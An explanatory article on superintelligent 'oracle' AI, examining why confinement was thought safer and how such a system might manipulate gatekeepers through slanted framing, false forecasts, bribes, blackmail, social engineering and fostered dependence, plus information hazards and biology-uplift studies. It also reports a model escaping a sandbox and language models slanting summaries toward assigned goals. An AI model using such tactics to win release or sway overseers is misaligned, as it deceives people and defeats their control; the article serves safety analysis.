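# Manipulation and Information Hazards in Reading a Superintelligent Oracle's Answers

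## What an oracle AI is and why it was thought safer

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions, and people take any action that follows. The idea comes from the study of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system much better than any human at achieving goals across most fields. Such a system could be very useful in medicine, engineering or government, but it could also be very hard to stop if its builders had specified its goals badly. Researchers proposed the oracle as a way to get the system's knowledge while avoiding that risk.

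According to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI". He later examined the idea with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*. They concluded that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. Much of the later argument concerns that potential danger.

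The word "oracle" has other uses. In computability theory, it means an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given problem, even one no computer could solve. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) also describe "domain-specific" oracles, which answer questions in a single field. Their example is computer algebra software, which differentiates and integrates formulas.

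Bostrom gives an even simpler example of a narrow oracle, a pocket calculator, which already beats every human at arithmetic. Nobody worries about reading its display, because each sum has one right answer and so there is no latitude in what it shows. An open-ended question such as "How should the city deal with its water shortage?" has many true answers, and Bostrom points out that an oracle would need some measure for ranking them. Much of the trouble with oracles comes from that ranking.

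### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems into "castes" by how they operate. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, summarizes the definitions. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives.

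For the city with the water shortage, an oracle would return a plan, which the water board could adopt, amend or reject. A genie given the command "cut the losses" would reschedule the pumps and dispatch the repair crews itself, then stop. A sovereign with the standing objective of keeping the city supplied would go on acting for years without further instructions.

These castes differ more in how people set them up than in what they can do. Bostrom holds that each could more or less emulate the others, so their ultimate capabilities do not differ. If a water board carried out every answer without reading it, its oracle would become a genie that acts through people. A short program that asked the oracle every minute what to do next, and then did it, would come close to a sovereign. *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, accordingly classes oracles as a subtype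 of genie. A system is an oracle because of a restriction that people place on it and have to maintain.

The leading AI systems of 2026 do more than answer questions. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes AI agents that now browse the web, buy things, write and deploy code, send email and move money. Building a pure oracle therefore means deliberately withholding tools that such systems ordinarily have.

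### Why an oracle looked safer

The simplest reason for thinking an oracle safer is that it has no robots, factory or bank account, so it cannot build anything or pay anyone to build it. Armstrong makes this point in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), a companion to his longer paper with Sandberg and Bostrom. He writes that an AI with access to a manufacturing base would have countless clever ways to escape physically, and that removing them is a definite achievement even if other routes stay open.

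An oracle's owners also choose the questions, so they can avoid subjects that frighten them and ask about matters where they have some way to judge the answer. Finally, people decide what to do with each answer. If an oracle produces a plan for the water supply, engineers can look for mistakes or get a second opinion before changing the pumps, or decide not to act on the plan. A genie by default would act without waiting for such a review, although Bostrom notes that its builders could add a preview function that made it describe its intended actions before taking them. He also observes that people who want to confine a genie strictly might do better to deny it direct access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

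Armstrong also argues that the builders of an oracle would have less to get right. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and utilitarians would each want an autonomous AI to act on their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. To estimate the difference roughly, Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of a thing. A full description of any group's values would be very long, and the description of a safe oracle omits nearly all of that material. He infers that a safe oracle is easier to build by many orders of magnitude, but advises readers not to take the estimate too literally.

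The inference is weaker than it looks because a short specification may still be hard to write in a form that a machine can follow. Armstrong points out that a rule that keeps the oracle in its box has to define what counts as the oracle, including copies of its code, slightly modified copies and any collection of programs that together behave as it does. It must also define space, time and the consequences of an action. So people could agree more easily on what the specification should achieve, but they may still not know how to write it.

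Restricting a system to answering questions allows further precautions. Its operators can reset it after each question, which prevents certain long-term plans from forming. They can also audit its answers. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then checking a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers. The auditors must choose which answers to check after the oracle has given them, since an oracle able to tell test questions from real ones could answer the two differently. The audit does not show how well the oracle answers questions beyond human reach, which are the ones people would want a superintelligent oracle for.

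Some writers favored oracles mainly because they might gain time. Sarma and Hay report the hope that an oracle might let researchers put off solving the value alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human ones, and might then help them design safe autonomous systems. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly recommended that, if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with constrained answers and no internet access rather than a general-purpose agent.

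### The box and the answer

Boxing means isolating an AI so that its answers are its only route to the outside world. In Armstrong's version, the AI is kept in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The cage is filled with inert gas or holds a vacuum, and it contains no machinery that the AI could move. It might also sit deep in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a human gatekeeper is ready to set off. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs.

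Most of the literature on oracles assumes, for simplicity, that the box is perfect. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explicitly assume that the AI can affect the world only through its answers. They also make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. Together, these assumptions set aside computer security, so any remaining danger must come through the text that people read.

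Real boxes are not perfect. In July 2026, as Raghavan and Schneier recount, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment, and the model escaped onto the open internet and broke into another company. That model was an agent with hacking tools, so the episode is poor evidence about a system that can only return text, but it does show that isolation can fail. Anyone who built an oracle would have to keep it confined as well as deal with the dangers of its answers.

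### Three dangers in an answer

The best-known danger is manipulation, in which the oracle chooses an answer for its effect on the reader rather than its accuracy or usefulness. Suppose the city's oracle falsely forecasts a disastrous pump failure so that a frightened water board will connect the oracle to the pumps. The argument that a capable oracle would have reason to do this starts from the observation that more control over the world helps with almost any goal.

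With selective framing, the oracle achieves the same end without a false statement, by choosing which true statements to make, leave out or emphasise. Its report to the water board might describe every known fault in the old pumps over twenty pages and give half a line to the cheap repair that would fix them. Selective framing is strictly a form of manipulation, but it deserves separate treatment because a reader who checked each sentence of that report would find nothing wrong.

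An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, whatever the oracle's motives. A complete and honest account of the weak points in a water supply would help both the engineers who protect it and someone who wanted to poison it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a class of two-sided conflicts, where public advice that always lets the defender find the best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find the best reply. Bostrom's warning that owners might misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended also concerns this kind of risk.

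The distinction matters because each remedy addresses only some of the dangers. Designing an oracle to gain nothing by influencing its readers would remove its motive for lies and slanted truths, but the account of how to poison the water would be just as harmful. A program that checked every statement for truth would catch the false forecast but pass the twenty-page report, because each statement in it is true.

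### Reward, episode and bit

Proposals for safer oracles rely on three technical terms. A reward is a number that scores what a system does, and designers build or train the system to make that number as large as possible. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that has to name the company whose shares will do best over the next week. With a list of *n* companies, and with *r* as the place in which the named company actually finishes, the reward is

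$$R = \frac{n - r}{n - 1}.$$

If the list has five companies, the oracle receives 1 when its choice finishes first, 3/4 when it finishes second and 0 when it finishes last.

An episode is one self-contained run of a system, after which its reward is fixed. In the share example, the episode starts with the question and ends a week later, when the operators look up the prices and compute the reward. An oracle that maximised only this reward would gain nothing from any effect its answer had after that week. If its reward instead depended on a year of questions, it could gain by giving a poor answer that made its readers more compliant later in the year.

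A bit is the information in one choice between two options, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Each further bit doubles the number of possible answers, so five bits can pick one company out of 32, and ten bits can pick one out of 1,024. A page of plain text, at about 2,000 characters of eight bits each, takes up some 16,000 bits on a computer. Its true information content is well below that because ordinary language has regularities, but a page still gives an oracle far more possible answers to choose from than a short list does.

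### The main views

Writers on AI disagree about whether confinement is worth attempting. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called it "intrinsically impractical" in 1993, because a confined mind that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them advice that happened to set it free. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom share much of this worry but still favour oracles over unrestricted AI, with several layers of precautions. Armstrong and O'Rourke would also change the oracle itself, either by limiting it to a short list of permissible answers or by rewarding it only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) supports the second design with an analysis in which the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies disappears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubts that "just answering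 questions" is a coherent way to avoid goals, because picking the few correct beliefs out of the many possible ones is already a goal-directed process, and one that more computing power would help. Proponents of "tool AI", which the EA Forum defines as AI that resembles a tool more than an agent, disagree with him, as does Yoshua Bengio, whose proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing aims of its own. Others would have a second AI argue with the first. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) supports this approach by arguing that an AI that benefits when people accept its answer may do better to name whatever they already think most probable than to argue for an unlikely truth.

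## The argument that an oracle can manipulate whoever reads its answers

When an oracle answers a question, it does something to the world, because somebody reads the answer and may then behave differently. The argument that oracles will manipulate their readers treats each answer as an action and asks which actions a very capable system would choose. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- The oracle prefers some states of the world to others, in the sense that they earn it more reward.
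- Its answers change what readers do.
- It can predict those changes well enough to tell which answer leads to which state.
- It therefore chooses its answers partly for their effects on readers.

Even an objective that doesn't mention power or people can give an oracle preferences about the world. Suppose the water board asks for next week's rainfall and rewards the oracle according to how close its forecast comes to the reading on the official gauge. The oracle can't change the rain, but it would score perfectly if somebody replaced the reading with a copy of the forecast. It would therefore gain from any answer that led a reader to give it control of the gauge. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that most oracles will have a motive to gain control by manipulating their users.

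The short article *oracle ai* argues that no box can cut an oracle off from the world, because it has an input and an output, and a sufficiently intelligent oracle could have a deep effect through those two channels alone. The article concludes that such an oracle is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals. Builders who could achieve that could build a safe unrestricted AI instead. If this is right, a safe oracle would not be much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI, contrary to Armstrong's hope. But the conclusion assumes that the oracle's goals concern what happens after people read its answers, which is open to challenge.

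### A model in which one answer leads to release

Armstrong and O'Rourke put the argument into a small mathematical model. They use a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards as it goes. The oracle starts in a state where a person has just asked it a question. It can give any of the ordinary outputs $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n$, which end the run, or an output $e$, which eventually leads people to let it out of its box. Release earns the highest possible reward and everything else earns strictly less. If the highest reward is 1, then

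$$R(e) = 1 > R(o_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A reward-maximiser picks $e$, however small the difference. An ordinary answer worth 0.99 loses to release just as surely as one worth 0.1.

The result follows directly from the assumptions, so the model cannot show that an output like $e$ exists for any real reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume one because they see no reliable way to estimate the danger. Nobody knows how powerful AI systems could become, when they might do so or how best to model them. It is also unclear how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions people would take. So Armstrong and O'Rourke design for the worst case, as they do when they treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent.

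They do list ways in which an answer might lead to the oracle's release. The oracle might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, use blackmail, or answer ordinary questions in ways that slowly change the world in its favour. In the water example, it could recommend one sensible piece of automation after another until the city had no engineers left who could run the pumps by hand. Connecting the oracle would then look like the natural next step, although none of its answers had mentioned it.

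The model leaves out the chance that an attempt fails, and adding it makes a useful difference. Let $a$ be the reward for the best honest answer, $b$ the reward for a manipulative answer that fails to bring about release, and $p$ the probability that it succeeds. The oracle does better by manipulating when

$$p + (1-p)\,b > a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

Suppose a successful manipulation earns the oracle a reward of 1 and its best honest answer earns 0.9. If a failed manipulation earns nothing, the oracle should try one only if its chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. If the manipulative answer is nearly as accurate as the honest one and earns 0.8 when it fails, a chance above 50 per cent is enough. If it is just as accurate, any chance is enough. So an oracle would have most reason to look for ways of influencing people that don't make its answers less accurate.

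### Social engineering and long conversations

Social engineering is the practice of getting past a security barrier by manipulating the people who guard it. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong calls it the oracle's most dangerous tool. He suggests thinking of the oracle as a committee of extremely intelligent and convincing people who cooperate perfectly at high speed. The oracle could work like such a committee because it is software, so its owners need to train it in a skill only once and can then copy it and link the copies together.

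Armstrong points out that an advanced oracle could promise a world without poverty, war or disease, so altruism would not protect a gatekeeper and might even make the offer more tempting. The oracle could look for each gatekeeper's weaknesses and exploit rivalries inside the institution that owned it. It could also gain power with little conversation, by supplying a useful technology with a flaw that nobody can detect, or by becoming so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did.

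Armstrong adds that most people can think of three or four plausible ways an oracle might talk its way out, and that the oracle would think of these and better ones. This is a reasonable argument that an oracle would have many methods, but weaker evidence that any of them would work. A confidence trickster also knows many methods, and most fail against someone who expects a trick.

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn particularly against long conversations with an oracle. The oracle may know little about the reader when it gives a single answer, but in a conversation each of the reader's replies shows it how they reacted to its last message. If the oracle thought a thousand times faster than a person, it would have the equivalent of almost 17 hours to prepare its next message while the reader spent one minute typing a reply. Pasting the previous answer into a new question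 also undoes much of the benefit of resetting the oracle.

### Choosing among true answers

Selective framing is harder to guard against than lying. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages departs from the one the evidence and context warrant, whether or not its individual statements are true.

Suppose engineers have written a report on the old pumps with ten findings, and the water board asks the oracle to summarise it in one sentence per finding. For each finding, the oracle can choose between two accurate sentences. For example, "The pumps broke down on 18 days last year" and "The pumps ran all day on 347 days last year" describe the same record. Ten such choices give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible summaries, so the oracle has 10 bits of choice that the findings don't determine. A fact-checker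 who compared the summaries with the report would pass all of them, leaving all 10 bits. A stricter check that passed only 32 would still leave 5 bits.

How much influence those bits give the oracle depends on the readers. Suppose the board, averaged over all the summaries, has a 30 per cent chance of voting to connect the oracle to the pumps, and that this chance varies with the wording in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 1,024 draws is, on average, about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so an oracle that could predict the board's reaction perfectly would find a summary that raised the chance to about 46 per cent. If its predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 with the real effects, it would reach about 38 per cent. If wording mattered very little, with a standard deviation of half a point, even perfect prediction would raise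 the chance to only about 32 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they let us separate the factors that matter, which are the number of acceptable answers, the sensitivity of the readers and the quality of the predictions. In this example, extra choice also brings diminishing returns. A report with twenty findings would allow more than a million summaries, and the best would raise the chance to about 54 per cent. Doubling the bits from 10 to 20 therefore increases the gain by only about half.

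Every summary in the example is equally accurate, so the oracle loses nothing by choosing the one that suits it. Any chance of success therefore satisfies the inequality above. Even a faint preference about the board's vote would decide which summary the board received.

Language models already shift their framing when given a goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 scenarios in which an institution informs a person who has a decision to make, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario contained six facts, three in favour of what the institution wanted and three against. Twelve language-model configurations wrote one neutral summary and another after an instruction that gave them the institution's role and objective but never asked them to deceive anyone. The researchers scored how far the second summary moved in the institution's favour,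 with zero meaning that the goal changed nothing.

| What could change in the summary | Lowest score among the 12 | Highest score among the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts it included | −0.004 | 0.031 |
| How much text each side received | −0.028 | 0.146 |
| Which facts came first | 0.035 | 0.171 |
| How many of the numbers it lost | −0.005 | 0.039 |
| How favourably it worded the facts | 0.146 | 0.305 |

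The models hardly ever dropped a fact to serve the goal. Even the highest inclusion score amounts to a shift of one fact in about every eleven scenarios. But the order and wording shifted in the institution's favour in all twelve configurations. One example is describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", which leaves the number correct. A reader who checked these summaries for truth and completeness would therefore have found little wrong with them.

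The study has two limits as evidence about oracles. The scores describe only the texts, and the researchers did not measure whether reading them changed anyone's decision. People also supplied the goal, so the results do not show that a model would slant its answers towards an aim of its own. They do show that a system confined to a fixed set of true facts still has considerable room to slant what it writes.

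The water board could defend itself by reading the original report, or by requiring standard wording for every finding, which would take away most of the oracle's choice of phrasing. These defences work when people have the underlying evidence and know what a fair summary would look like. For questions beyond human reach, the oracle may be the only source of both the evidence and the standard for a fair summary.

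### An interpreter between the oracle and its reader

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider putting a second AI between the oracle and the reader, but they do not think it helps. This interpreter would restate the oracle's answers in neutral language, so nobody would see the oracle's own words.

It is hard to decide how capable the interpreter should be. A simple interpreter can remove emotional language, but it has to work with the content it receives. If the twenty-page report gives the cheap repair half a line, a faithful restatement will be just as lopsided. To correct this, the interpreter would have to know what a balanced answer looked like, and for hard questions that requires roughly the knowledge people wanted from the oracle. An interpreter with that knowledge is itself a very capable AI whose answers people read, and its owners would have to trust it for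 the same reasons and on the same evidence as the oracle. The interpreter is also a reader, so an oracle that could predict the interpreter's behaviour could choose its answers based on how they would be translated.

An interpreter could still reduce the oracle's freedom by discarding information. If it turned the 1,024 summaries into 64 standard texts, the oracle would have 6 bits of choice instead of 10. The protection would then come from the smaller number of possible messages, and the board could get it more simply by allowing the oracle fewer answers.

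### The AI-box experiments

Writers who doubt that a gatekeeper could resist an oracle often point to a game that Yudkowsky devised in 2002. Some people had told him that no AI, however intelligent, could talk them into releasing it. He proposed testing this in a private online chat, with him as the confined AI and the other person as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand never to give in, and Yudkowsky would pay them a small sum if they kept the AI confined.

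Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for a stake of $10, and David McFadzean did in July for $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, which makes the three wins in five attempts that Armstrong cites.

Before the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, and says he had voluntarily followed those for the AI's side. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, nor does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint. The gatekeeper must keep talking throughout but may resist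 by any means, including illogic, simple refusal or dropping out of character. The AI player decides the results of any imaginary test, so the gatekeeper cannot declare that the AI's cure for cancer killed the patients. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he thought people who read the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how he won. Some forum readers suspected that he had persuaded the gatekeepers that a reported win would do good by making people take AI risk more seriously. His rules exclude real-world considerations of this sort, and he has denied using any special trick. Hal Finney, one of his readers, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, which would at least have shown how firm the gatekeeper's resolve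 was.

Other people have since played the game under similar rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes an amateur gatekeeper giving in to an amateur AI player. Another gatekeeper held out for the full time but said they were less confident afterwards that a good AI player could not win.

The five original games are very weak statistical evidence. Three wins in five comparable trials would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and these trials were not comparable. Yudkowsky's first opponents sincerely believed that nobody could persuade them, whereas he thought the later ones were mostly curious. The stakes rose at the same time, so we cannot tell which change caused his losses. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

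Some differences between the game and a real case make the gatekeeper more likely to give in during the game, and others make it less likely. A gatekeeper who gives in during the game loses ten or twenty dollars and endangers nobody, whereas a real gatekeeper would be guarding something that mattered and could take a week to think or consult colleagues. But the AI player is only human, has a couple of hours, and may not use bribes, tricks or gifts that hide a danger. A real oracle could also offer benefits that the gatekeeper knew to be real.

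If the players kept to the rules, the games refute the claim some people had made that no words could make a determined person release an AI, because one counterexample is enough to disprove such a general claim. The games do not show how often a superintelligent oracle would succeed against trained staff who work in pairs and read short answers to technical questions.

### How well the premises hold

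The premise that answers change what readers do is the easiest to defend, since an answer that changed nothing would be useless. Recent experiments also show that plain information can influence readers, as rhetoric can. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. When the researchers removed the AI's instruction to persuade and limited it to facts and counterarguments, belief fell by an average of 11.6 points, not detectably less than with the instruction. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A reader who distrusts emotional appeals is therefore still open to influence. In this case, though, the facts moved people towards the truth, which is what a good oracle should do.

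False claims do not seem necessary for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a model told to use fabricated information made a larger share of inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggest that an AI can also persuade effectively without being superintelligent. Such studies usually measure shifts in opinion. Getting someone to break a safety rule they are paid to uphold is a much larger change, so these results are only indirect evidence that an oracle could do it.

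The premise about prediction depends on how much the oracle has to predict. An isolated oracle might know nothing about the members of the water board. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong replies that an oracle could deduce a huge amount from any question people ask, and that its owners could not tell how much they were revealing. The oracle may not need to know much about individuals anyway. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that answers with more detail and moderate confidence persuaded more than other answers did, and a writer could apply that finding to strangers.

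It is fairly easy to predict that one wording will work slightly better than another, but far harder to predict that a particular text will lead, through a chain of human decisions, to the oracle's release. Greater intelligence cannot replace facts that the oracle has no way to obtain, and a failed escape attempt might alert its operators. The argument is therefore stronger as a prediction of slanted answers than as a prediction of escape.

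The premise that the oracle has preferences about what its readers do is the weakest, because designers have some control over whether it holds. In the rainfall example, the oracle could gain by influencing a reader only because its reward depended on a gauge that the reader could reach. If the operators settled the reward before anyone saw the forecast, a system that maximised it would lose that motive, even if it understood its readers well and could easily persuade them. A system that only predicts and has no goal might also lack the motive, though whether such a system is possible is disputed. *oracle ai* also goes too far here, because an oracle need not share human values if its reward ignores everything that happens after people read the answer.

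However, designers cannot simply declare that an oracle lacks these preferences, because training may leave it with a different goal from the one its reward expressed. Armstrong describes a related difficulty in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Teaching an AI to be safe by rewarding good behaviour is much easier than writing out a complete formal goal with the same effect, but it is much harder to confirm what the AI has learned from rewards than to confirm that it is following a written goal. The people who read the answers would therefore be relying on a motive that nobody had been able to inspect.

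## Answers that are dangerous even when the oracle is honest

An oracle that answered every question truthfully and did not care what people did afterwards would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but its answers could still be information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm.

### How true information does harm

Four types of information hazard in Bostrom's catalogue apply directly to someone reading an oracle's answer. Much of the catalogue concerns other matters, such as insurance markets, embarrassment and spoiled film endings.

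The most obvious kind of information hazard is a data hazard, in which specific details, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon, are dangerous. The honest account of weak points in the city's water supply is a data hazard, since an attacker who already had the will and the equipment might lack only those details.

A general idea can be dangerous even without details, and Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. His example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Learning that something is possible can also make people more likely to try it and succeed, and confirmation from an accurate oracle is especially encouraging. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that some cheap method could disable every pump in the country, and asks the oracle whether one exists. If the oracle is right 99 per cent of the time, a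 "yes" raises the attacker's estimate to 50 per cent. If it is right 99.99 per cent of the time, a "yes" raises the estimate to 99 per cent, and the attacker then knows that a search is worth the expense.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the effective ones, and that defenders who concentrate on one kind of attack may reveal which kind looks most promising. If the water board asked the oracle to rank 200 published faults by the damage they could cause, the ranking would contain no new fact about any of them, but it would spare an attacker most of the work of finding the most damaging ones.

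Knowledge can also endanger the person who holds it, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. After Stalin's second wife apparently killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate were later sentenced to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. An official who asked an oracle which of their superiors took bribes, and received a correct list, could be in similar danger even without acting on it.

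Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing rather than suppress the information, because knowledge is so beneficial and ignorance is often more dangerous. He also warns that secrecy has often served the interests of the people who keep the secrets. The owners of an oracle would therefore need some way to pick out the few questions whose answers would do more harm than good.

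### Predictions and problems

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish predictions, which ask "what would happen if" people did something, from problems, which ask "how can we achieve" some result. They think problems are riskier. People supply the course of action in a prediction, but in a problem the oracle has to find it, and it may find one that nobody had imagined, with side effects nobody thought to rule out. If the water board asked how to halve leakage within a year, an honest oracle might name a sealant that did so but slowly poisoned the soil, because the question mentioned only leakage.

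The distinction between asking for predictions and asking for solutions is useful, but people can get around it. A board could list a thousand possible plans, ask what would happen under each, and choose one using predictions alone. It could choose only among plans its staff had thought of, so asking only for predictions makes the oracle's answers both safer and less useful. Some predictions are also dangerous in themselves. The answer to "What would happen if someone damaged this valve?" is a prediction, and it could be just what an attacker wanted to know.

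### Deciding which questions to ask

The 2012 paper also considers ways to control the questions, such as publishing them in advance. This would make it harder for owners to use the oracle for private gain, and outsiders could point out dangers the owners had missed. But publication can itself create an attention hazard, since a question about defending the reservoir tells everyone that the board is worried about it. Publication therefore works less well for the subjects that most need scrutiny than for harmless ones.

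Another proposal is to ask a question only if nine-tenths of voters approve. This strongly protects against a faction that wants the oracle's help against everyone else, since slightly more than a tenth of the voters could block its question. It protects much less against a danger that few voters can see. Suppose there are 20 voters, so that three votes against block a question, and each voter has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a hidden danger. Three or more would notice it only about 8 per cent of the time, but at least one would notice it 64 per cent of the time. In this invented case, a discussion where one worried member could explain the danger to the others would matter far more than the size of the majority.

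The owners could also ask the oracle to withhold any answer that would be too disruptive. This is the only one of the three proposals that could work for dangers humans cannot foresee, since the oracle may be the only party able to foresee them. But the oracle would have to judge how much disruption is too much. Cheap clean power, for example, would ruin some industries and help billions of people, so deciding whether to reveal it would require some view of which outcomes are good. Armstrong had hoped that the builders of an oracle could avoid writing human values into it, but this proposal would require them to do so.

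A refusal can also reveal dangerous information. If the oracle refuses only when an honest answer would be dangerous, then its refusal to discuss a cheap attack on the pumps confirms that there is one. Bostrom similarly notes that an adversary who discovers that someone is censoring an idea may infer that it is valuable. The owners could make refusals less informative by having the oracle refuse some harmless questions at random. If one question in a hundred were dangerous and the oracle also refused nine of the other 99, a refusal would indicate danger only one time in ten, but the owners would lose about a tenth of the useful answers.

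### The question nobody thinks to ask

All three proposals are easier to apply when the question looks dangerous. Wentworth (2020), in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, describes a case where it doesn't. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the GPT language models, to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works, the user shares the plans online, and the world gets clean power. The user never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to mention the risk. Once the design is in wide use, people eventually discover the risk themselves.

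Wentworth argues that nobody can take back information after sharing it, so a rule that an AI may only do reversible things does not cover its answers. He also argues that people cannot be relied on to ask the right questions, particularly about systems too complicated for them to understand, which is where a powerful AI would be most valuable. He compares such an AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. Some saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, and he would like AI designers to build in comparable protection, because they would have to think of a danger only once, rather than leaving users to think of it every time.

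One reader of the post objected that supporters of tool AI never claimed that it could do no harm, only that it would not work against its users. That is correct, so the scenario is no evidence for manipulation. Another reader saw the story as one about the spread of dangerous technology, which calls for control over who can use a model and what they can do with it. Such controls could help if experts examined the plans before anyone posted them, but the experts would have to notice the danger that the user had missed.

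A further objection was that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous tools. How much this helps depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose each new AI design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding a catastrophic danger that nobody asks about. After 10,000 designs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. If people halved the risk after every thousand designs, that chance would never rise above about 18 per cent, however many designs they made. But people have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, and they can't learn from one that destroys them.

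The fault might also come from the way a system learned to answer. One commenter supposed that 99 per cent of the people able to invent such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1 per cent would publish. A system trained to imitate human writing would then write as an inventor who had missed the danger. Another commenter suggested that the system should talk to users until it was confident that they understood the consequences of their request. This would have prevented the mistake in Wentworth's story, but the system would also have told every user who asked for a generator that the design could become a bomb. That conversation is therefore safer before the public has access.

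### What novices have managed with AI help

Present AI systems are far from the imagined oracle, but they already answer questions in fields where knowledge can be dangerous. Researchers have measured how much those answers help people with little training, which they call uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence.

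On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The researchers had turned off the safety classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, so blocking by those classifiers does not explain the result. Transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect information for one of the harder tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that part of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

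The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent in the two groups, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, which estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and a large benefit. The group with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing.

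The difference was much larger on computer-based work. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models also did better than experts limited to the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The two studies suggest that answers can quickly supply knowledge, but that a lack of practical skill still limits what a beginner does with it. A superintelligent oracle would presumably make fewer mistakes than the 2025 models, but it would still have to teach manual skills through text. A reader who already had those skills would need much less from it.

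### Expert teams and refusals

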